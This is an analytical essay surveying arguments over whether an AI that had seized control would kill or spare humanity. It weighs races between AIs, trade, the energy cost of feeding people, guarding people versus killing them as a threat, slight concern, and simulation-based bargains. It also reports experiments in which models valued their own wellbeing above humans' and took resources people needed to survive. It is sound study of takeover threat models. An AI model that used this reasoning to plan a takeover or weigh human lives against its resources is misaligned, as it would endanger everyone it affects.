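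Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AI systems at war might have to develop quickly or seize resources from people to win. He argues that developing a couple of days sooner hardly changes how much AI systems end up with in total, but can give one of them a much larger share. If capacity doubles every week, a two-day lead gives one side about 22% more, which might decide a war between otherwise equal sides. On this view, agents could prefer people to survive and still kill them because they think slowing down would risk defeat.

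Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If he is right, the winner would soon need to give up only as little as a lone agent would to leave people alive, though people would still have to survive the fight.

People could also lose what they need without a war. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction but no single person or machine is the cause. In one of them, automated companies trade mostly with each other and gradually stop needing people as workers, managers or customers. Competition pushes them to produce more, and they use up or spoil things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch calls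 this kind of process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend much on which agents carry out which parts. A company that held back would lose business to one that didn't, and production would continue much as before.

One objection to Critch is that a company that faithfully served its shareholders would seem to have no reason to help destroy what they need to live. It could automate everything, trade with the other companies and produce just as efficiently, while still using its profits for its owners' benefit. The story ends in extinction only if the companies pursue production for its own sake or fail to reach a bargain that would leave all their owners better off. Competition can explain why a company doesn't hold back alone, but not why very capable systems would fail to agree on a limit when their owners' lives depended on it.

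If the two rivals both pause for four weeks, each keeps its half, and they lose only the 15 trillionths that a lone agent would have lost. Two agents that cared slightly about people would therefore do much better by agreeing to slow down than by racing. Only one of them would need to care, because it could compensate the other for the delay with a tiny part of its share. Greenblatt treats a race as a reason for people to die only if the AIs can't coordinate and an agent that spared people on its own would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. He also notes that if even some of the AIs want to expand quickly, they will do so unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

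The agents might fail to agree because each has much to gain by cheating. With weekly doublings, one that secretly kept growing through a four-week pause would finish with sixteen-seventeenths of their combined total, so each would need to detect the other's cheating within days. Very capable agents might manage this by inspecting each other's software and factories, which human governments rarely allow. The danger is greatest if the race begins before they can do so, while most of their industry is still on Earth. Even a successful agreement would protect people only if some party to it wanted them protected, since two agents indifferent to people could agree to divide the Earth and each convert its half.

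## Whether people would be worth trading with, or worth removing

An agent that places no value on people might still keep them alive if they were useful to it, or if it would lose more than it gained by fighting them. It might also decide that people were dangerous, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another.

### Comparative advantage

The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, if each does what it is best at relative to its other options.

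Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big*, illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain if Sylvania sells hotdogs for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns each. In Yudkowsky's example, the price is two buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs.

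If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, the range of prices would stay the same and Sylvania would still save its five hours. For this reason, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people could keep trading with AI systems long after the systems surpass them at everything.

However, the principle guarantees only that Sylvania does at least as well as it would alone. That guarantee is valuable if Sylvania keeps its wheat fields and ovens, but it doesn't protect someone who owns nothing and has to live on wages. As an essay on the economics website Econlib notes, comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

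Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 of billable time, so she pays an accountant, Betty, $300 to do them, although Betty takes twice as long. But if Alice could run a copy of herself for $200 an hour, the copy would finish the taxes for $100, and Betty could no longer charge more than that. If Betty needed $150 for food and rent, she couldn't live on what the job paid. Software can copy itself, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would probably run short of chips or energy before it ran short of time.

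### What it takes to keep a worker

The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Some of it grows animal feed and fuel, so a plainer diet might need only about half as much. Sunny ground receives around 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. At that rate, one person's farmland receives 200 to 400 kilowatts to support a body that runs on about 100 watts.

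An agent could put solar panels on that land instead, or feed the worker in some way that needed less energy:

| How the agent feeds one person | Electricity it could otherwise use |
| --- | --- |
| Crops on ordinary farmland | 40 to 80 kilowatts |
| Crops under lamps | 10 kilowatts |
| Food made with no energy wasted | 0.1 kilowatts |

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common machine for AI work in 2024, draws about 10 kilowatts. To be worth keeping, a worker fed on crops grown under lamps would have to be more useful to the agent than one such server running day and night. A worker fed from ordinary farmland would have to be more useful than four to eight such servers. People can still do many things that no server can, even one connected to a robot. But chips will improve, while people will keep needing about as much food as they do now.

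More energy alone wouldn't change the agent's decision, since it could use each extra 10 kilowatts for another server. Salib and Goldstein reply that the decision depends on what the agent is short of. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it has plenty of energy but too few chips, it may prefer to hire people to maintain its server racks so that its chips are free to find primes. People don't need chips to live, so it could pay them in things it has plenty of. If it is short of energy, they expect it to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

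A shortage of chips would probably be temporary, because an agent with spare energy would have a strong reason to build more chip factories. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, which would help people. But the same ability would also help it end the chip shortage that made people worth hiring.

### Taking instead of trading

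The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, but a powerful agent could also seize the other side's resources. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, in which it could make fewer than two hotdogs. If it seized Sylvania's land and workshops and worked the same 45 hours there at its own speed, it could make 75 hotdogs. A country might not have enough workers for this, but an agent could make copies of itself.

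Yudkowsky points to European colonisation, where gains from trade didn't stop settlers from taking Native Americans' land. Extensive trade, especially in furs, made some Native American nations valuable partners for generations. Trade can delay dispossession while one side needs the other's skills, but it doesn't make the land less desirable.

### Horses, cows and ants

Horses are the usual example of workers whom technology made redundant. Their numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, because a horse's work was often worth less than the hay it ate. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that the remaining horses are mostly there because some people like having them around. The comparison is good evidence that a useful creature can become too expensive to feed, but horses never owned the fields that grew their hay. People who owned farms could feed themselves without selling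 the agent anything, provided something stopped it from taking the farms.

Another objection is that people have far more power than cows and haven't wiped them out. Soares answers that nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply, he expects the cow population may collapse too. An agent would likewise stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Being useful also guarantees little, since farmers keep cows in enormous numbers but kill most of them young.

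Grace (2023) thinks ants could do work worth trading for, and so disputes the common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue to a crack that nobody can reach. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor every day. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which she prices at $3 in sugar, so she guesses that a colony might work for $5, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

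Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. AI systems can talk to people, so that obstacle wouldn't apply. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might be easier for the agent than killing them.

This is a good reply to the idea that great power makes trade pointless. But as Grace acknowledges, ants can do things that people can't, and at some point people may have no such advantage over AI. She even suggests that AI systems might want to trade with ants for longer than with us. People could also offer to move out of the way, but that would be worth only as much as the trouble it saved the agent, and they would have nowhere to go if the agent wanted the whole planet.

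### Reasons for peace

AI systems depend on people to mine metals, run power stations, make chips and repair almost everything. An agent that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity. There are far too few robots to replace human workers, and building enough would take years even with very fast growth. Until then, the agent has a strong reason to keep the economy running, which means keeping many people fed and reasonably cooperative.

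The agent's dependence on people protects them only until it can replace them, and gives it a reason to work towards replacing them. It also protects some people more than others. An agent that needed electricians might feed their families to keep them working, but it would have less reason to feed a country that supplied nothing it used.

Another reason for restraint is that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could then expect to end up with 40%, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

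A stronger agent would concede less. If it had a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect to end up with about 98%, so it would give people at most 2% to avoid fighting. That could still be enough to live on, since 2% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs is about 300 kilowatts per person, roughly what their farmland receives now. People therefore don't need much bargaining power to survive, but they do need some, because an agent that was certain to win a war that destroyed nothing would have no reason to concede anything.

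The balance of power would also change after the agreement. A growing agent might accept 98% this year and find next year that it could take everything. People might foresee this and attack while they still had a chance. Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

### Legal rights for AI systems

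Salib and Goldstein think changing the law could make peace more likely. Under present law, an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. A capable system whose goals differ from its owner's would therefore have reason to resist, and people would have reason to shut it down first.

One model treats the conflict between people and the agent as a game. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, attacking scores higher, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

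Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that an AI would trust people to respect it once it became expensive. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless too, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. In the paper's model, each such trade gives both sides 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud or violence.

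The model depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more of them were needed. But if each trade is worth $\gamma$ times the one before, even an endless series is worth only $3/(1-\gamma)$ points, which is more than 5,000 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9994. An agent that valued each trade 0.1% less than the last would prefer to attack, however long the trading could continue.

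The model also treats the attacker's gain as a fixed sum. But real land and factories keep producing, so an agent has to compare what it would get by trading with people to what it could produce on their land without them. The second amount rises as machines improve.

Salib and Goldstein also note that cooperation emerges in their model only if the trading has no fixed end. If both sides knew the date when the agent would stop needing people, each would expect an attack then and have reason to attack a day earlier. The same reasoning applies to the day before that, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date could prevent an attack for a while, though perhaps less well as the date became easier to predict.

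They support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is reasonable evidence about groups that have to go on living beside each other, but much weaker evidence about an agent that could replace the other side with machines.

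Salib and Goldstein's argument that legal rights would restrain AI systems mainly concerns systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. They would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves without oversight, because large numbers of coordinated copies could upset the balance. The incentives that legal rights create probably wouldn't restrain an agent able to convert the world's matter, unless people still had something it needed.

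Property rights might protect people even after their work had lost its value. Retired people already live on pensions and savings, and workers rarely try to take these away. If there were many AI systems, each might oppose a rule allowing theft from the weak, because the rule could apply to it once newer systems had made it obsolete. A system that could get rich lawfully would also gain little by robbing people who owned very little.

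Property law would protect people only if the AIs couldn't agree on a rule that protected their own property but not people's. Human societies have often made such rules, enforcing contracts strictly among citizens while allowing slavery or the seizure of foreign land. AI systems might find it easy to distinguish themselves from people. A single agent without rivals wouldn't need property law.

### People as a threat

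In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill people even if they had nothing worth taking. He points out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. The first could try to secure all its infrastructure against whatever people built next, or watch everyone closely enough to stop them. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than either, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring.

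Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the economics of advanced AI, replied in the comments that guarding people would take very few resources. The agent could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using much more energy than the person's body does. It would already have secure robots and software throughout its territory, so it would only need to copy them.

If the guards used ten times as much power as the people they watched, guarding 8 billion people would take about 8 trillion watts. That is about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output, a negligible share for an agent with a complete Dyson swarm. But it is also about 40% of the power humanity uses today, so Shulman's reply is much stronger for an agent that has already expanded into space than for one that has just taken over.

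Christiano similarly thinks a weak AI might find it hard to stop people from being a threat without killing them, but that the problem would be negligible for a very powerful one. He says even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of people seriously inconveniencing it.

Christiano gives no calculation for those odds, which depend heavily on how long people remain under guard. A one-in-a-trillion chance of escape each year adds up to about 0.5% over the 5 billion years the Sun has left. But an escape needn't be a disaster for the agent. A new superintelligence that captured all the sunlight falling on the Earth would still have less than a billionth of the power available to an agent that had surrounded the Sun. It would need an enormous technical advantage to overcome that difference.

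The agent could also stop people from building a rival by destroying the data centres and chip factories they would need. Training advanced AI currently takes huge data centres, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Losing these would set people back by years, and the agent could check for new ones far more easily than it could follow 8 billion people. Hidden computers and more efficient training methods would make this less reliable over time, but by then the agent might be too strong for a rival to threaten.

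An indifferent agent would probably still kill everyone, because killing them might take a single effort, while guarding them would go on for as long as they lived. Shulman's argument matters for an agent with some other reason to keep people alive, because it implies that the agent could do so safely.

The threat of people building a rival superintelligence would matter most soon after a takeover. Before then, the agent may still need human workers, and an attempt to kill everyone might fail. Much later, it could defeat anything people built. In between, there may be a period when its machines can run the economy without people, but a rival could still defeat the agent.

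## Whether slight concern for people would be enough

A patient agent without rivals would lose so little by sparing people that even a very weak preference for their survival might save them. Slight concern here means a preference for which the agent would give up about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI that had taken over would be likely to have such a preference, and whether people would survive if it did.

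In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues from how humans behave. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, sparing strangers they mostly don't care about, or respecting gods who probably don't exist. A billionth would be $100,000 a year, roughly what it costs to employ one skilled person in a rich country.

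He sees little reason to think that only humans care this much. An AI would come from human civilisation and would have always dealt with people. It might also end training with a messy collection of preferences, any of which could involve its makers. In another exchange with Soares, he added that developers train AI systems to imitate people and to seem kind. Competition would also do little to remove a preference that takes up a trillionth of an agent's resources, because such a preference barely slows the agent down.

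As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from many evolutionary accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived among relatives they couldn't reliably identify, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replies that having many separate causes makes kindness look less strange, because a different kind of mind could have its own set of causes. He takes more seriously the argument that training would eventually remove an AI's kindness if it kept losing the AI reward. Evolution made humans kind before they were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter.

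Soares thinks that what an AI cares about matters much more than how strongly it cares. He writes that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. If the AI cared about something that only resembled human welfare, caring a million times more wouldn't help anyone.

Greenblatt disagrees, arguing in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a small preference for respecting what existing people want is reasonably likely to appear by default, even if developers make no serious effort beyond what is commercially useful. A commenter asked whether alignment would then be easy, since developers would only have to amplify a preference that was already there. That doesn't quite follow, because they would have to find the right preference among many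 others and strengthen it without strengthening similar ones. But the question is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks both that slight concern is common and that alignment is very hard.

### The billionaire comparison

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the agent to Bernard Arnault, who he says has $170 billion. If the agent has all the Sun's light, asking it to spare the Earth's share is like asking Arnault for $77.18, which he wouldn't give you just because he is rich.

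Billionaires give away much more than $77, but Yudkowsky explains that his point is narrower. Arnault's wealth means he could easily buy a $77 cookie, but it is almost no evidence of whether he wants one. The comparison therefore answers people who think the size of the solar system will protect us from an agent that doesn't care about us, but not Christiano, who thinks the agent may care a little.

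The Arnault comparison does show that needing only a small share of the agent's resources wouldn't be enough to save people. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before he ran out of money, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on. If he chose among them at random, you would probably get nothing. Slight concern for people would help only if something made them stand out from everything else the agent could use a billionth of its resources for.

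People would probably stand out to an AI that had learned from their writing and taken over their planet. A closer comparison might be Arnault paying $77 to prevent the destruction of his home town, which he almost certainly would do. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offered the real example of Jeff Bezos, who paid to raise Apollo 11 rocket engines from the seabed and gave them to the Smithsonian. The public got something of value from a billionaire's slight concern without being able to choose what it was.

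### A share of resources or a fixed amount

Suppose that sparing people would take a billionth of everything the agent could eventually own. Ord gives the number of reachable galaxies as 20 billion, so that share would be 20 galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives 4 billion, so it would be four. Even a one-month delay would lose the agent about a third of a galaxy, using Ord's figure.

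A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that these losses are huge, even if they look small as fractions. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An agent that values people slightly and galaxies a great deal might likewise take every galaxy, unless its other desires had diminishing returns or it liked variety for its own sake.

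Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth of the AI's resources. He agrees that an AI might prefer a universe with people in it, all else being equal, and still kill them for one more galaxy. He calls that a slight preference and doesn't think it is enough. So the two sides agree about what each kind of agent would do, but disagree about which kind is likely.

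Much depends on how an agent values additional resources. Suppose two agents start with one star each, and each values human survival as much as gaining a second star. The first agent values resources linearly, so $R$ stars are worth $R$ to it. The second has diminishing returns, with $R$ stars worth $\ln R$, so each doubling adds the same value. Sparing people always takes a billionth of what the agent has.

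| Agent | Value of human survival | Loss from sparing people with 1 star | Loss from sparing people with $10^{21}$ stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Diminishing returns | 0.69 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-9}$ |

If each agent has only one star, both spare everyone. With $10^{21}$ stars, the low end of Ord's range, the linear agent would lose a trillion stars to save something it values at one star, so it doesn't spare people. The other agent still does, because its loss is the same as it was with one star. Since both agents treat people identically while they have few resources, we couldn't infer which kind a weak agent was from its good treatment of people.

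For a linear agent, human survival has to be worth more than the galaxies it would lose, which is 20 in this case. Suppose instead that an agent with diminishing returns divides its concern between survival, with weight $w$, and the logarithm of its resources, with weight $1-w$. It spares people if

$$w > (1-w)\times 10^{-9},$$

so survival needs only about a billionth of the total weight. The agent can also care about any number of other things, since their combined weight can't exceed $1-w$.

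An agent with a fixed amount of concern for people would delay its expansion very little for their sake. An hour's delay would lose it at least 20 million stars, so an agent that valued stars linearly, and humanity at one star, would wait less than a fifth of a millisecond. It might leave people a star once its expansion was well under way, but they would have to survive until then.

It is unclear which kind of concern an AI would have. One commenter thought that caring in proportion to one's wealth reasonably describes both some human behaviour and minds whose parts bargain like members of a parliament, but doesn't fit agents trained by reinforcement learning well. Another thought that if a superintelligence were as insensitive to scale as humans are, it would lose many of its general abilities. Greenblatt didn't think this was obvious. An agent can correctly calculate how many stars it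 has and still care less about each additional one, so insensitivity in its values needn't make it worse at arithmetic or planning.

Yudkowsky has a stronger argument for the linear view. He expects training to produce values with many parts, and thinks at least one part would probably extend over the whole world without limit. That part would always gain from more energy. This shows only that the agent would keep expanding. Whether it would kill people for 20 more galaxies also depends on how much weight it gives the unlimited part relative to its concern for them.

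The agent's concern might also take the form of a reluctance to kill. Greenblatt notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or wipe out aliens for their resources when they would give up so little by leaving them alone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly expected AI systems to learn respect for the boundaries of other beings. An agent with this motive wouldn't try to create humans, but it would avoid harming those who already existed. The size of the universe matters much less to such an agent, because it isn't choosing the best possible arrangement of matter.

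Others doubt that humans respect those weaker than themselves in a way that would reliably protect them. One of these sceptics imagined a planet of aliens whose morality required them to build a paperclip maximiser and let it turn them all into paperclips, including their children. Many humans would want to stop them by force. This suggests that respect for others gives way when their customs seem monstrous enough, so similar respect from the agent would protect people only if it didn't find human customs monstrous.

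Even concern measured as a share could fail to save people for more ordinary reasons. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, because arranging anything takes effort, although an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at it. An AI might also care about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, which would make its concern harder to satisfy. This probably wouldn't change the conclusion much if the AI could protect most species by leaving the Earth habitable, which would take about a billionth of its resources.

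### Keeping an altered humanity

An agent could care enough to keep humanity and still change it beyond recognition. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't count an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as survival. He compares this to people preserving nature, who might remove predators to reduce animal suffering or adjust the landscape to suit their taste, and end up with something quite unlike the original.

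A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made the same point with an analogy to pets. A plush toy may be enough for someone who wants a pet, and an agent that liked having humans around might likewise be satisfied with simple imitations of them.

This objection applies even though sparing people would take few resources. An agent that slightly prefers an altered humanity will choose it over the original if both take the same resources, however few. Soares says he might pay $5 for every fish to get what it wanted, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expects an AI to help people according to its own standards, as he would with the fish.

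Christiano replies that people who want to help someone usually stop if the person hates the help. He distinguishes liking cows as objects, which someone could satisfy by designing better cows, from caring whether actual cows get what they want. He thinks humans have a little of the second kind of concern. An agent with that concern could avoid doing something that people consider as bad as murder by asking them, without a complete theory of human welfare.

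This answer works well for the clearest cases, because nearly everybody would object to being replaced by a copy and a very capable agent would know it. It works less well for gradual change. Soares worries that people would approve every step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. An agent that only granted wishes might let all but the most careful people ruin themselves. He also asks what it would mean to satisfy the preferences of a baby, who has no opinion about whether to grow up.

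Oliver Habryka, who took part in the same discussion, doubts that the idea of respecting existing beings would survive much reflection. He expects an AI to revise concepts such as "existing" and "preference" as it learns more, much as modern people no longer worry about offending the spirits once thought to make plants grow. It might then direct its kindness towards some idealised human or towards minds that don't exist yet. Christiano and Greenblatt both find it implausible that reflection would lead humans to kill everyone who was alive. Human reflection is only weak evidence about an AI's, but Habryka is also partly predicting what humans would conclude, and that prediction seems too pessimistic.

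The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with more or less arbitrary goals would keep the people who already exist and warp them in some direction it preferred, though he gave this only as a possibility worth taking seriously. If that is right, slight concern for people makes extinction less likely but does not make it likely that people would keep the lives they want.

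### Permanent disempowerment as the default

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov expects humanity to survive on a sliver of the reachable universe, because he thinks the agent would care slightly about people and sparing them would take few resources.

Nesov expects the necessary concern to come from training on human writing, or from attempts at alignment that only partly succeed. If humans discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that posed no danger and took almost no resources to preserve, most people wouldn't want it to die out. He thinks the first AI systems able to do research without human help might feel much the same about us.

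These systems might also be wary of building something smarter than themselves, because a superintelligence could threaten their values as well as ours. Nesov thinks they might therefore delay it, perhaps for decades, until they knew how to pass on what they cared about. The agent that eventually had the power to convert the world would then be more likely to share their slight concern for people. One commenter instead expected any true AI to want to speed up development, since nobody had shown that it would prefer its present values to those of a smarter successor.

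Nesov also explains why people might be treated better than farm animals. Farmers make animals suffer because this makes meat cheaper, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so nothing to gain from hurting them. The species that humans drive to extinction are often hard to notice or protect, but a superintelligence could easily notice and protect people.

One reader objected that humans have treated indigenous peoples badly and have let species die out because they didn't care enough about them. Nesov replied that nobody has the resources to help every endangered species and worthy cause, whereas an AI would have only one humanity to save. He accepts that his argument requires the AI to care at least a little, and that needing few resources to save humanity "only helps up to a point".

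His conclusion is plausible for an agent that would set aside a share of its resources for people. It is much less plausible for the linear agent in the example above, which would convert people even though it cared about them as much as its counterpart did. Calling disempowerment the default therefore depends on an assumption about how AI values scale. The octopus comparison doesn't establish that assumption, because people have never had to choose between octopuses and resources on the scale of 20 galaxies.

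### What language models say about the value of lives

Researchers can't observe how a superintelligence would value people, but they can ask current language models to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position.

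They then fitted a utility, meaning a numerical value, to each outcome. Because models don't always give the same answer, the method treats each utility as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, a model should choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

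If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

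Mazeika and colleagues compared lives by varying the number of people in each outcome and fitting the curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$. They report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some humans.

The shape of the curve is more relevant to slight concern than these ratios. A logarithm often fitted the answers very well, which means that the models' stated values have diminishing returns. If an AI's value for galaxies also had diminishing returns, a small weight on human survival could be enough. But a logarithmic value for lives would also weaken its reasons to save everyone. Going from one person saved to a thousand would give 30% of the gain of going from one to all 8 billion, so such an agent might be nearly satisfied with a small population.

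The ratios depend on how the question is asked. A reader who reran the experiment pointed out that the original question could sound like a choice between two pieces of good news. When he stated that the people not chosen would die, GPT-4o's ratio fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and its ratio of Christian to atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The paper's first author replied that the two wordings describe different situations, and that letting models reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to one. Other researchers found that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally when they allowed it a neutral answer.

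The finding about selfishness has a similar weakness. In the reader's smaller test, GPT-4o mini valued extra years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant, so it may not have taken "you" alone to mean an AI.

*LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (Arctotherium, 2025), a pseudonymous blogger's rerun of the method on newer models, reports that most models valued some groups' lives less than others', while Grok came close to treating them equally. Such differences could decide who lived if an agent's concern for people were close to the necessary level, but not if it were far above it, because the agent would then spare everyone.

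*Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether models have stable values. It systematically varied statements along 100 "ladders" and checked whether the models' preferences changed sensibly. With reasoning turned on, the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Reasoning seemed to matter more than size, which conflicts with the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence grows with scale.

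Consistent answers also needn't lead to consistent actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy, but the paper argues that such preferences don't work as incentives when a model is carrying out a task. A model that reliably says it would save people may therefore make no effort to save them.

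Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, came closer to testing what models do when concern for people conflicts with their own interests. They placed 11 models in a simulation where each needed resources to survive. A model could use a permitted supply, cooperate with others, or take a forbidden resource that people critically needed. Some models behaved ethically throughout, some exploited people, and others changed their behaviour with the circumstances. Many models behaved worse when resources were scarce.

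That result is more worrying on the linear view than on the view that returns diminish. An agent that values every galaxy equally always behaves as if resources were scarce, while scarcity would affect one with diminishing returns less and less as it grew. None of these experiments tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving a model budgets of very different sizes, keeping the share needed to protect people the same, and seeing whether it was still willing to give up that share.

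## Whether outsiders could pay an agent to spare people

An agent with no concern for people might still spare them if somebody else rewarded it for doing so. The people it had defeated could offer little, since it could take whatever they owned. But a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI systems might own billions of galaxies, and might give up a tiny part of them to save people it would never meet. The agent would have to decide whether to spare people before hearing from any such civilisation, and in most versions of the idea it would never hear from one.

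### Rewards from a simulator

Rolf Nelson proposed a scheme of this kind in 2007 on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined a rogue AI about to turn the Earth into computers to calculate a number to 400 decimal places. Nelson wanted people to promise that if they ever built a friendly superintelligence, they would have it copy the rogue AI into a simulated world and watch what it did. They would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared humanity, and otherwise switch it off. A real rogue AI that had read the promise on the Internet couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

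In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general method anthropic capture. The AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward.

Nelson's reward suits an agent with a task it can finish. Permission to keep running would not be enough for a paperclip maximiser, and *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes offering it planets. In this proposal, a human civilisation has built an AI it can trust and spread through much of the reachable universe. The civilisation simulates many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, in enough detail to fool a young AI that is only just able to take over its world and hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself.

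To earn the reward, an AI that takes over one of these worlds must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. Before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real, it must also rewrite its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

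A real AI that has just taken over faces the same choice. Let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose it values every planet equally. By complying, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and gives up one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. Complying is therefore better if

$$10p > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{11}.$$

The agent can still convert everything else it reaches. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much of a universe. But by then it will already have bound itself to leave people alone.

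The value of $p$ depends on how often people succeed in controlling AI. If they succeed in a share $q$ of worlds and then run $n$ simulations in each, while an AI takes over in the rest, then

$$p=\frac{nq}{nq+1-q}.$$

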